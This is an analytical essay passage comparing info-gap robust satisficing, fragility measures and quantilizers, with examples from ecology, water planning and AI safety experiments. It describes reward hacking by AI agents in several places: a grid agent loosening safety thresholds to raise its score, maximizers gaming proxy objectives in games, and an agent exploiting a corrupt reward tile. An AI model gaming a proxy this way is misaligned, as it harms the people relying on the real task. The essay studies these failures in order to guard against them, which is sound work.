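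Sniedovich's dilemma also leaves out a middle case, in which an estimate is better than a guess but nobody can say by how much. Ben-Haim's examples include long-range climate models and the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem. Someone in this position could reasonably think the truth is more likely to be near the estimate than far from it, and so prefer a plan with a wide margin for error. This is probably the strongest argument for info-gap robustness. But it relies on a rough judgment of probability, as the defense based on the proxy theorems does, and the theory is supposed to work without one. In *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, a review of the theory's use in ecology, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) list the "ad hoc introduction of notions of plausibility" among their concerns.

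Sniedovich favors global methods from robust optimization, which consider the whole range of possible states. But in his two-asset example, the returns can be any numbers, including large negative ones. Every portfolio could then lose without limit, so a worst-case analysis over the whole range cannot rank them. An analyst would first have to bound the returns, and Ben-Haim argues that sometimes nobody can do this responsibly.

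### The dispute among ecologists

The best-known ecological case is the Sumatran rhino. In the 1980s, conservationists had to choose between captive breeding, a new reserve and moving the animals elsewhere. Experts estimated the probabilities of hazards such as poaching, disease and demographic accidents, and analysts ranked the options by expected utility. In the philosopher Jan Sprenger's simplified version of the case (*Environmental Risk Analysis*, 2012), captive breeding has an expected utility of about 0.16 and each alternative about 0.09. Policymakers chose captive breeding, with disastrous results. Sprenger attributes the failure to the captive population's vulnerability to demographic accidents.

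In 2005, Helen Regan, Mark Burgman, Ben-Haim and colleagues reanalyzed the decision using info-gap theory. Captive breeding was the best option only when they allowed for small errors, and a new reserve was more robust when they allowed for larger errors.

This is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem, because the analysts already knew that captive breeding had failed, and one bad outcome does not show that a decision was unreasonable. The simplified figures also suggest that the original ranking could stay the same despite a considerable error. If only the probability of demographic accidents were wrong, and the other hazards became proportionally less likely, that probability would have to rise from 50% to about 85% before captive breeding had the lower expected utility. An info-gap analysis can show how large an error would change the advice, but not whether an error that large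 is likely.

In *Fooled by local robustness*, published in the journal Ecological Applications, Sniedovich (2012) warned ecologists that radius-of-stability models are unsuitable when the range of possible states is vast and nobody can say which are likely. Burgman and Regan responded in a 2014 letter to the same journal, arguing that info-gap theory fills a gap in applied ecology and dismissing some of the criticism as "haggling over terminology". Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, replied that maximin and the radius of stability had filled any such gap decades earlier.

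Burgman had offered a more modest defense in 2008. He argued that a manager eventually has to commit to one model and buy the reserve or build the fence. The manager then wants to know how far reality can depart from that model before the decision stops being acceptable. This accurately describes what robustness measures, and the invariance theorem does not undermine it. Sniedovich objected that researchers promise much more in their published applications. He cited a 2006 paper that Burgman co-wrote, which recommended info-gap analysis as standard practice in planning nature reserves.

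In a 2014 essay that the Info-Gap Center reprints, David Fox, a statistician who had once published with Ben-Haim, sided with Sniedovich about the supposed gap. Fox saw nothing fundamentally wrong with the theory, but considered it little more than a formal sensitivity analysis, a check on how conclusions change when the inputs do. He thought it would belong among the tools of risk analysis if case studies showed that it led to better decisions than older methods, but he found such evidence lacking.

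Sprenger thinks info-gap analysis improves on naive expected-utility maximization, partly because analysts can start from their best scientific model. But he agrees with Sniedovich that it measures local robustness, and that maximizing the margin around a grossly mistaken estimate would be clearly inadequate. He considers local robustness especially relevant when there is only one reasonable model and its parameters are uncertain. When structurally different models compete, as in climate science, he wants policies to be based on conclusions that hold across those models.

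Hayes and colleagues found that almost all the ecological applications they reviewed varied the parameters of a model and ignored possible errors in its structure, which can be just as severe. An AI agent's designers should worry about the same omission. The electricity-grid agent's proxy objective leaves out the risk of a catastrophic blackout, and varying the weights it gives to outages and test results would never reveal that.

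A partial remedy, which Sniedovich also recommends, is to repeat the analysis from several starting points. Suppose the investor takes the estimates (16, 14), (14, 16) and (20, 20) seriously. An equal split has a robustness of at least 7.07 under all three, which is the highest minimum of any mixture. The robustness of putting 3/5 in the first asset falls to 6.66 under (14, 16). Using several estimates protects the investor against relying on one bad guess, but only if at least one of them is reasonably close to the truth.

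### Does covering every distribution help?

The fragility model from operations research seems better able to answer Sniedovich's objection. It guarantees a limit on the expected shortfall under every distribution, and that limit rises with the distribution's distance from the estimate.

The invariance theorem does not carry over to this model. Capping the error at 10 units reversed the fragility ranking of plans C and D. So the fragility rule depends on how far the possible states extend, as Sniedovich says a method for severe uncertainty should.

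The rule can also be less sensitive to the estimate. In the two-asset example, let the distance be the size of the error in the pair of returns, with no upper limit. Any mixture whose estimated return meets the target then has a fragility of √(d² + (1 − d)²). An equal split minimizes this, so it is the least fragile choice for every estimate in the table above. The estimate affects the choice only if the equal split would miss the target. With an estimate of (16, 2), for example, the equal split would return 9, which is below the target, so the investor would have to put at least 4/7 of the budget in the first asset.

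This stability comes from letting very large errors determine the choice, which can waste good information. If the estimate were (30, 11), the least fragile choice would still be an equal split, while the info-gap rule would put about 95% of the budget in the first asset. An investor with even moderate confidence in the estimate might well prefer the info-gap choice.

The fragility model's guarantee also becomes less useful as the error grows. If the estimate is (16, 14) and the true returns are 20 away from it, the equal split could return as little as 0.86, and the fragility bound would allow a shortfall of up to 14.1 from a target of 10. For the same portfolio, info-gap theory guarantees a return of 10 for errors up to 7.07 and offers no guarantee beyond that. The fragility model limits the shortfall at any distance, but that limit doesn't ensure an acceptable return when the estimate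 is badly wrong.

How useful the limit is depends on where the estimate came from. If the estimate summarizes a large sample from the environment in which the agent will act, statistical theory can indicate how far the true distribution is likely to be from it, and so how large a shortfall to expect. This is the easier case in Sniedovich's dilemma. If the estimate is an AI agent's opinion of an untried plan, the inequality still holds, but nobody knows what distance to put into it.

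## Who sets the target and the measure of error?

A designer who accepts the case for robust satisficing still has to supply a target and a scale for measuring error, because neither info-gap theory nor the fragility model provides them. Either the target or the scale can determine which plan the agent chooses.

In the three-plan example, plans A and B are equally robust at a target of 68. At a target of 69 the agent chooses plan A, whose robustness is 0.78 against 0.73 for plan B. At 67 it chooses plan B, whose robustness is 0.87 against 0.83 for plan A. Setting the target on the wrong side of 68 is a small mistake in terms of robustness, but the plans can have very different results. If the error turned out to be 2 units, plan A could be worth as little as 20, while plan B would be worth at least 50. A designer who wants a modest agent therefore has to worry about a two-point change in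 the target, even though they may have chosen it because it was a round number.

### Setting the target

The easiest case is a task that comes with a requirement. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) give two examples from water planning: a city's water supply has to meet demand, and a stream restoration project has to stay within its budget. They recommend threshold-based measures of robustness for requirements like these, and other measures when the aim is to maximize something. One project can involve both, as when the restoration budget is fixed but the planners want the greatest ecological benefit the money can buy.

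A firm requirement may still need interpretation before it becomes a number. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, planned 50 years of water supply for part of Sussex in England. When they simulated the existing system over the previous 50 years, its last reserve, a reservoir, fell below its minimum level on 20 days. Customers had found the service acceptable, so Roach and colleagues set the target at the same level of risk. Their formula multiplies the fraction of days with a shortage by the total volume of water missing, which gave a figure of 0.425. By this formula, 40 days of shortage with half as much water missing in total would be just as acceptable, though customers might not agree.

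Designers of AI agents could also base targets on past performance, for instance by requiring the level human workers reach now. This won't work for tasks that nobody has done before.

If no requirement sets the target, designers could set it by accepting a fixed percentage loss from the best estimate, as Long and colleagues suggest. The best estimate in the three-plan example is 100, so a tolerance of 30% gives a target of 70 and selects plan A, while 35% gives a target of 65 and selects plan B. Any tolerance above 50% selects plan C. Nothing in the example favors one percentage over another.

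A percentage tolerance also makes sense only if the score has a meaningful zero. Money has one, but a score that an AI system has learned from people's comparisons of its answers usually doesn't. Adding 100 points to every plan's value doesn't change how the plans compare. But a tolerance of 35% would then give a target of 130, equivalent to 30 on the original scale, so the agent would switch from plan B to plan C.

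The remaining option is to look at the whole curve of robustness against the target. Sniedovich, in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, complains that Schwartz and colleagues take the "good enough" result as given, when nobody can choose it sensibly without seeing how much robustness they would give up for it. Ben-Haim makes much the same point when he describes people going back and forth between possible targets and their robustness.

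The curve doesn't show where to stop lowering the target, though. In the three-plan example, each extra unit of robustness requires lowering the target by 40 points at first, but by only 5 once the target is low enough for plan C. In any linear example, the required reduction can only stay the same or shrink as the target falls, because the agent can switch to less sensitive plans. Someone who waits for the reduction to become too large will therefore keep lowering the target. They could instead decide that a robustness of 1 is enough, but that means choosing a radius, which the target was supposed to make unnecessary.

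### Tasks with and without natural targets

Many of the tasks people give AI agents come with limits. An agent booking a trip has a budget and an arrival time, and one designing a machine part has a tolerance the part must meet. But these limits often cover only part of the task. For example, a budget caps the cost of a vacation without specifying how good the vacation should be.

Other tasks, such as increasing a company's profits or speeding up medical research, have no obvious point at which more stops being useful. Designers can set a target, say a 5% rise in profits, but a company whose rivals manage 8% will probably want to raise it. This is a problem for using targets to limit ambition, because a limit would be most useful on open-ended tasks like these.

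A natural target can also be set for the wrong quantity. For example, designers could require the electricity-grid agent to allow no more than two outages a year, but the agent could meet that target by loosening the safety thresholds.

### Putting errors on one scale

At a target of 60, plan B is more robust than plan A, by 1.33 to 1.00. This depends on somebody's judgment that one unit of error could cost plan A 40 points. If they had judged the figure to be 20, plan A's robustness would be 2.00, higher than plan B's, and plan B would no longer be the most robust choice at any target. The agent would choose plan A for targets above about 47 and plan C for lower ones.

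Which plan counts as more robust can depend on how errors in different quantities are compared. Changing the scale of all errors together doesn't matter, because it multiplies every plan's robustness by the same factor. Many analysts use fractional errors, but the ranking can still depend on the choice of units. Suppose one plan relies on an estimated temperature of 20°C and fails above 25°C, while another fails if a price rises by more than 20%. In Celsius, the first plan is more robust, because it can withstand an error of 25%. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 77 degrees, so the first plan can withstand an error of only 13% and the second is more robust.

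McPhail and colleagues left info-gap theory out of their comparison of robustness measures, partly because they think it assumes that uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. That criticism isn't quite fair, since Ben-Haim lets analysts give each quantity its own rate, though they then have to justify the rates.

Roach and colleagues had 72 possible futures for the water supply, each a 50-year sequence of river flows, and no easy way to measure how far apart two sequences were. So they ranked the sequences by how badly the existing system would cope with each. For each plan, they started from the middle of the ranking and moved outward to neighboring sequences for as long as the plan met its target.

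This ranking did not always suit the upgraded systems. In one illustration, a plan fails in a scenario whose worst shortage comes early, before the plan has added enough water. The same plan could succeed in another scenario that ranks as more severe, but this does not count in its favor because the search stops at the first failure. In effect, how far a future is from the estimate can depend on the plan.

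### Wasserstein distance or KL divergence

The fragility model has the same problem, because the choice between Wasserstein distance and KL divergence can reverse its ranking. In an invented example, a builder's past deliveries were either on time or 10 days late, equally often. The builder can choose between two contracts and wants an average loss of at most $2,000. The flat contract costs $1,000 for any delivery up to 10 days late, plus $5,000 for each further day. The daily contract costs $300 for each day of delay.

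| Contract | Average loss in the records | Fragility with KL divergence | Fragility with Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $1,000 | 0 | 5 |
| Daily | $1,500 | about 2.1 | 0.3 |

(Losses are in thousands of dollars for the fragility figures, and the Wasserstein distance is in days.)

An analysis using KL divergence leaves out delays missing from the records, so the flat contract, which costs the same in both recorded cases, has no fragility. One using Wasserstein distance allows for longer delays, which would be ruinous under the flat contract. A builder has reason to prefer the first analysis if sure that no delivery will be more than 10 days late, and the second otherwise. An AI agent considering an untried plan is usually in the position of the unsure builder.

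But Wasserstein distance brings back the exchange-rate problem. If the losses also depended on the price of timber, the builder would have to decide how large a price change to treat as equal to a day's delay. KL divergence doesn't require this decision because it doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

### What happens when planners change the measure

In 2018, McPhail and colleagues tested how much these choices matter in practice by applying ten measures of robustness to three planning problems: water supply in Adelaide (72 options, 125 scenarios), the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 options, 28 scenarios), and flood protection on a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine (11 options, 3,000 scenarios). For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both put two options in the same order. Two random rankings would agree about half the time.

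| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Rhine: damage | Rhine: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average result and worst result | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Best result and worst result | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Largest regret and shortfalls below the median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

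Some measures are nearly interchangeable, but agreement between others depends heavily on the problem. In Adelaide, many options did not meet demand in any year of the worst scenario, so a ranking by worst results treated them as equal. The 6% for Lake Como means that the rankings were almost completely reversed. One measure in that comparison adds up how far an option's poorer results fall below its own median, so an option that performs equally badly in every scenario gets a perfect score.

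None of these ten measures uses a target, so the table does not show how often info-gap rankings would change. Roach and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing a modified info-gap analysis with a second measure, the share of all 288 combinations of supply and demand in which a plan meets the same target. The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. They often began with a large new reservoir, while the other method tended to choose a cheaper scheme for reusing wastewater and add more supplies later. The two methods also searched for plans differently, but Roach and colleagues think this had little effect. Moving the starting point of the info-gap analysis hardly changed the results, except for plans with low robustness.

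*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) found that info-gap theory and Robust Decision Making led to "similar but not identical" recommendations on greenhouse gas emissions. According to Sniedovich's reviews, a draft of the paper compared four strategies across 2,662 possible states of the world. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) tested four measures of robustness, two based on regret and two on thresholds. According to McPhail and colleagues' summary, the regret measures tended to agree, but the choice of measure could significantly affect which option ranked best.

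*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that rankings can be stable. It compares 4,611 possible plans for controlling a town's pollution of a lake. Using 11 measures of robustness, including one based on a threshold, it tests how the results change when the scenarios are spread evenly, clustered around a few futures or arranged from best to worst. The robustness figures often changed by more than 10%, but the order of the plans usually changed little. The main exceptions were measures of how results vary, such as shortfalls below the median.

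This is reassuring about the choice of scenarios, but the ranking of plans is less stable in other cases. McPhail and colleagues cite an airport planning experiment in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptable one across a narrow range of future demand, but worse across a wide range. The lake study also changed the scenarios for every plan at once. An analyst who halves plan A's sensitivity changes only that plan's robustness, which is much more likely to change the ranking.

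The measure may matter more when a search algorithm optimizes it directly. Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, compared this approach with first finding the best plans for individual scenarios and then picking the most robust. At a proposed Australian reservoir, the two approaches gave nearly the same robustness when the scenarios were similar. The direct search gained most when it used shortfalls below the median, where it could reach almost perfect scores. That measure rewards consistency even when performance is poor, so a plan with a nearly perfect score may still perform poorly. An AI agent that searches for robust plans would need a measure that doesn't give poor plans high scores.

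Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, also found that performance varied considerably across robustness measures. They recommend treating the definition of robustness as one of the problem's uncertainties. That is sensible advice for a study of possible policies, but an agent that has to act would still need a way to combine the results from different definitions.

### Are these inputs harder to supply than others?

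Supporters of robust satisficing reply that a target is at least easier to choose than a radius, which, as Ma and colleagues point out, takes a lot of data to set well. This is convincing when the target is an amount of money, but less so when it is an AI agent's learned score, because a designer may have no better idea what a score of 60 means than what a radius means. A target also replaces only the radius. The fragility model still divides the shortfall by a distance, and someone has to choose how to measure that distance. That choice is fairly easy in Ma and colleagues' problem, where the only uncertainty is how much buyers would pay for one product.

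Past errors can sometimes provide the scale. Zhao and colleagues point out that a forecast alone doesn't show how wrong it might be, and that errors may be larger in some situations or in one direction. If an agent had a record of how plans like A and B had turned out, whether plan A's sensitivity should be 20 or 40 would be largely a factual question. The analyst would still have to choose a formula for scoring each error. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting the score for the predicted size of the error could make decisions worse, because those predictions were noisy.

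Defenders can also reply that every decision rule needs inputs. An expected-utility maximizer needs utilities and probabilities, and a quantilizer needs a base distribution and a fraction q. The need for a target and a scale therefore cannot by itself count against robust satisficing. How accurate the inputs have to be matters more.

The sensitivity estimates don't have to be very accurate in the three-plan example. At a target of 60, plan A's estimate leaves 40 points to spare and plan B's leaves 20, so plan B is more robust whenever plan A's sensitivity is more than twice plan B's. If plan B's sensitivity is 15, any figure above 30 for plan A gives the same choice. A designer who is confident that plan A's sensitivity is more than twice plan B's doesn't need a full set of probabilities to make this choice.

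But an AI agent might compare millions of plans, and no designer could judge the sensitivity of each one. If the agent's own model estimates sensitivity, a mistake that makes a plan look more valuable could also make its value look more certain. Designers could instead set a general rule in advance, such as assuming larger errors for plans that differ more from what people have done before. They would then have to decide what counts as different, and that decision would largely determine how much the rule restrains the agent.

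## Is a quantilizer itself a robust satisficer?

An agent that assumes larger errors for unusual plans needs a measure of how unusual a plan is. A quantilizer has one in its base distribution, which gives unusual actions a low probability. Its designers supply this distribution over actions and trust it to be acceptably safe on average. They could use, for example, a record of what people do in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy objective and samples from the top fraction q.

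For one simple model of error, sampling at random leads to the same behavior as calculating each plan's robustness and choosing the most robust one, though the two procedures look very different.

### Taylor's limit on hidden cost

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper, using the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. If the agent caused a crash, that would be a hidden cost, meaning harm from its actions that its proxy objective does not count. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

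Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, U(a) its proxy score and c(a) its hidden cost. (This U is unrelated to the sets U(h) in info-gap theory, and k below is an amount of cost, not a fragility.) Suppose hidden cost is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution. A q-quantilizer, Q, takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so

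E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = E_γ[c]/q ≤ k/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times the base distribution's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

The electricity-grid agent loosened safety thresholds to raise its score. If human operators do this on one shift in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer that samples from their behavior will do it on at most one shift in 100, however much it raises the score, whereas a maximizer will do it every time. This limit holds even if the designers didn't foresee the danger.

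Plain satisficing permits a plan in which the agent builds or becomes a maximizer. The same limit applies to this kind of plan, and MIRI points out that a quantilizer will probably avoid it if it is very unlikely under the base distribution.

Taylor also proved that no other policy achieves a higher expected proxy score under the same limit. If a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, it breaks the limit when all the hidden cost falls on that action. So a policy that stays within the limit can give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. It maximizes its expected score by giving that much to the highest-scoring actions until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

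A maximizer has no comparable protection, even when its score is very accurate. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent whose learned values and its designers' true values both run from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that, for a state drawn from a sampling distribution, the probability that the two differ by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some learned values meet this guarantee and still lead a sufficiently powerful optimizer to the worst possible state. The proof constructs them by adding a spike to the learned values at that state, narrow enough that the guarantee still holds. It does not show that training is likely to produce such values.

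Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as one way forward but don't calculate how well one would do. We can calculate a bound from their test. The learned values exceed the true ones by at most α + β on average over the sampling distribution. If a quantilizer uses that distribution as its base, its results will fall short of their scores by at most (α + β)/q on average. With α and β both at 0.001 and q at 0.1, that bound is 0.02.

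### When actions have hidden benefits

Taylor's limit assumes that the proxy objective never undervalues an action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this assumption and defines a robust reward problem, which consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward (the proxy score), a set of possible implicit rewards, and a distribution of human demonstrations. An action's true value is the sum of its explicit and implicit rewards. The agent knows only that the implicit reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations, and it looks for the policy with the best guaranteed performance.

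The idea is that designers can leave something out of the score as long as the demonstrations show it. Nobody told the grid agent not to change the thresholds, but the operators almost never changed them.

| Possible hidden effects | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited costs, but limited benefits or none | A quantilizer |
| Limited costs, unlimited benefits | Either maximizing or imitating the demonstrations |
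| Unlimited costs and benefits | Imitating the demonstrations |

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset hidden costs in the average. Suppose nine actions in ten have a hidden benefit of 10 and the tenth has a hidden cost of 90. The average hidden effect is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the costly action has the highest score, a 0.1-quantilizer will always choose it. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be as large as b, the expected loss can reach k/q + b(1 − q)/q, which is 90 in this example.

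When benefits have no limit but costs do, a maximizer can lose at most the largest possible hidden cost, and an imitator can lose at most k on average. No policy can guarantee a better result than the better of these two. When both costs and benefits are unlimited, any policy that departs from the demonstrations takes some action more often and another less often. An enormous hidden cost on the first action and a matching benefit on the second would leave the demonstrations' average cost unchanged but cause the agent an enormous loss.

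This last case is a serious problem for very capable agents, whose actions could be hugely beneficial or hugely harmful. Taylor similarly found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The robustness result below applies only to the case Taylor started with, in which hidden effects are always harmful.

### Hidden cost as the horizon of uncertainty

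Carey fixes k and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value, which is a maximin problem. An info-gap analysis would instead fix a target and find how large k could get before the policy might miss it. This step does not seem to appear in the literature on quantilizers, so the following derivation has no published source.

In the nominal model, the proxy score is correct and the hidden cost is zero. At horizon k, the agent allows for every non-negative hidden cost function whose average under the base distribution is at most k. The set of these functions expands as k grows, as info-gap theory requires. The target r is the minimum acceptable expected true value of the policy.

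A policy p gives each action a probability p(a). Let M be the highest value of p(a)/γ(a), the most that the policy multiplies any action's base probability. The worst pattern puts all the hidden cost on the action with the highest ratio, so the policy's expected value can fall to E_p[U] − k·M. Setting this equal to r and solving for k gives

robustness = (E_p[U] − r) / M.

This is the familiar formula, estimated value minus target divided by sensitivity, with M as the sensitivity. To find the most robust policy, note that

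E_p[U] − r ≤ E_p[max(U − r, 0)] ≤ M · E_γ[max(U − r, 0)].

The left inequality holds because replacing negative numbers with zero cannot lower an average, and the right one holds because p(a) is at most M·γ(a). Dividing by M shows that no policy's robustness exceeds E_γ[max(U − r, 0)].

A policy reaches this maximum if it never takes an action that scores below r and multiplies the base probability of every other action by the same factor. Sampling from the base distribution only among actions that score at least r does both. That policy is a quantilizer, with q equal to the base distribution's probability of scoring at least r. Conversely, every quantilizer is a most robust policy for the target equal to its cutoff score.

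Suppose there are ten actions, equally likely under the base distribution, with scores of 10, 20, and so on up to 100. The target is 75.

| Policy | Average score | M | Robustness at target 75 | Guaranteed value if k = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer (q = 0.1) | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 55 |
| q = 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 4.0 | 72.5 |
| q = 0.3 | 90 | 3.33 | **4.5** | **75** |
| q = 0.4 | 85 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 73.75 |
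| q = 0.6 | 75 | 1.67 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Imitator (q = 1) | 55 | 1 | 0 | 50.5 |

The actions that score 80, 90 and 100 all reach the target, so the most robust policy chooses among them at random. It can withstand an average hidden cost of 4.5, compared with 2.5 for the maximizer. The last column gives the result for Carey's version of the question. If the designers fix k at 4.5 and maximize the guaranteed value, they get the same policy, which guarantees 75.

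The guaranteed value equals the cutoff score because adding an action raises the guarantee only if the action scores higher than the current guarantee. Each added action spreads the possible hidden loss more thinly but can lower the average score. So the agent should add actions, from the highest score down, until the next one scores below the current guarantee.

The fragility rule from operations research also produces a quantilizer here and, as in the three-plan example, is the more modest of the two rules. If the distance is the average hidden cost under the base distribution, and that cost has no upper limit, a policy whose average score meets the target has fragility M. The least fragile policy is therefore the quantilizer with the largest q that still averages 75, which is q = 0.6.

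So quantilization and robust satisficing use the same decision rule but model error differently. An analyst who gives each plan its own sensitivity gets an ordinary info-gap ranking, and one who limits the average hidden cost under a trusted base distribution gets a quantilizer. Other assumptions lead to other rules. For instance, if very large hidden costs are also exponentially rare under the base distribution, the natural penalty is the policy's KL divergence from that distribution.

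The maximum size of the hidden costs also matters. If the designers knew that no action in the example could have a hidden cost above 20, the maximizer would guarantee at least 80, more than the quantilizer's 75.

### Why the agent has to randomize

In the earlier example of plans A, B and C, randomizing would not have helped. At a target of 60, plan A has a robustness of 1.00 and plan B has 1.33. Tossing a coin between them would give an estimated value of 90 and a sensitivity of 27.5, for a robustness of 1.09. Each plan's error could reach its maximum regardless of the other's, so mixing a plan with a less robust one could only lower its robustness.

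In Taylor's model, hidden cost has a fixed budget, so a large cost on one action leaves less for the others. Suppose plans A, B and C have base probabilities of 1/40, 1/15 and 1/5, and the remaining actions are worthless. An agent that always chose one plan would have a sensitivity of 40, 15 or 5, as before. But if it samples from A and B in proportion to their base probabilities, choosing A about 27% of the time, its robustness is 2.33, the sum of the two plans' separate robustness figures. In the ten-action example, the separate figures are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 4.5.

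In that example, the modesty comes from randomizing. The single most robust action is the one that scores 100, because all ten actions are equally common and so have the same sensitivity. A robust satisficer that did not randomize would therefore behave exactly like a maximizer. It would choose a single lower-scoring action only if that action were sufficiently more common.

Hidden costs can easily be related to scores, because disabling a safety check or cheating on a test may be what makes an action score so well. This is a reason to guard against hidden costs that fall exactly where they do the most damage, even without an adversary. If hidden costs were unrelated to scores, the maximizer would get the highest score at no extra expected cost. Randomizing helps when harmful actions are a small part of the high-scoring group. *Embedded Agency (2019)* compares this to taking a random apple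 from a large heap with one rotten apple.

If every high-scoring action is harmful, randomizing among them does little good. Suppose all of the top 10% do 50 units of hidden harm and the rest do none. Then k is 5, and Taylor's limit on the harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is 50, which is exactly how much it will do.

The guarantee also covers only the average, so a single draw can be much worse. In the ten-action example with k at 4.5, one action could have a hidden cost of 45. If that action is the one that scores 80, the agent has a one-in-three chance of getting 35, even though its expected value is still 75. Designers who need every result to reach the target cannot rely on this guarantee.

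### Choosing the base distribution and q

The two approaches need similar kinds of input.

| Input | Info-gap ranking of separate plans | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Nominal value of each plan | Proxy score of each action |
| Scale of error | Sensitivity of each plan | Base probability of each action |
| Level of ambition | Target | Fraction q, or a target |

With a base distribution, designers don't have to judge how sensitive each plan is. The base distribution also handles arbitrary ways of dividing a plan into options. If someone splits an action into two versions, the two share the original base probability, so the combined chance of choosing either one stays the same.

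But a quantilizer's safety then depends on whether the base distribution is safe. Cross and colleagues describe a railway agent that controls two switches. The designers value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash, but the agent wrongly values it at 1. If the base distribution makes all four settings equally likely, the quantilizer with the best guarantee has q = 0.75, and it crashes the trains a third of the time. If the base distribution is the behavior of human signal operators who cause a crash one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer will cause a crash at most one time in 100,000.

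Human behavior is therefore a better starting point than a random choice, but designers rarely know how often people take rare actions. To be 95% confident that people take a disastrous action less than once in a million times, designers would need about three million records without a single instance. If they use a model trained to imitate people, its mistakes matter most for these rare actions. A model that takes such an action 100 times as often as people do makes the guarantee 100 times weaker.

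The base distribution also limits what the agent can achieve. Suppose one human plan in a million would solve some difficult problem. To choose such a plan reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of one in a million, and then its expected hidden cost could be a million times the base distribution's. It can never choose a plan that has zero probability under the base distribution. This restriction is necessary because the average hidden cost gives no information about such plans.

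*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from, how to estimate the expected error, and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It cautions that designers can keep improving an agent's apparent performance by accepting more risk, until it fails, possibly without warning. In the ten-action example, moving q from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the average score from 90 to 100 but lowers the guaranteed value from 75 to 55. The designers can see the score rise, but they can't see the guaranteed value fall unless they know k.

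The info-gap version lets the designers set a target instead. With a target of 75, q is 0.3 whatever k is. This is easier if they know what result they need, but they still need some idea of how much hidden cost the base distribution carries to tell whether a robustness of 4.5 is enough.

An agent with a fixed target and one with a fixed q also behave differently when conditions improve. If better tools double all ten scores, an agent with a target of 75 can accept seven of the ten actions, so its behavior moves closer to the base distribution. A 0.3-quantilizer stays as selective as before and benefits from the higher scores.

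### Experiments with quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of a quantilizing agent in a small grid. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a reward of 0.1. It also had a corrupt tile that appeared to give a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, was spending almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent had a similar observed reward and a much higher true reward, though its results varied far more.

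This variation is expected. An agent that picks at random among the tiles that seem better than empty ones has a four-in-five chance of picking a real goal when there are four goal tiles, and its average true reward is 0.72. With one goal tile, it has a one-in-two chance and an average of 0.45. Everitt and colleagues found that the best cutoff depended on the number of goal tiles, which an agent in a new environment may not know.

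In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations in three modified games. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the top fraction of the demonstrations, ranked by the proxy objective. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with an agent trained to maximize the proxy objective.

| Game | Demonstrations | Proxy objective | True objective | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
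|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Much better at q = 0.01, similar otherwise |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, less a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

The maximizers did badly on the true objective in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game, but a quantilizer clearly improved on imitation only in Hopper, so the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong.

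Video Pinball should have been the best case, because it is the only one of the three games in which hidden effects are always harmful. But lowering q did not clearly raise even the proxy score there, so the networks had not learned to play like the better demonstrations. One reason may be a lack of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations for Hopper. Each result also came from only five training runs. Carey describes using values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the reported results go down to 0.01. The experiments are good evidence that these proxies were dangerous to maximize, but weak evidence about how much quantilization adds to imitation.

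Similar methods have since become common in training language models, usually to improve their answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* describes rejection sampling, in which developers generate many answers, score them with a learned reward model and train the original model on the best ones. WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat both used it. The procedure is much like Carey's, except that the examples come from a model instead of people.

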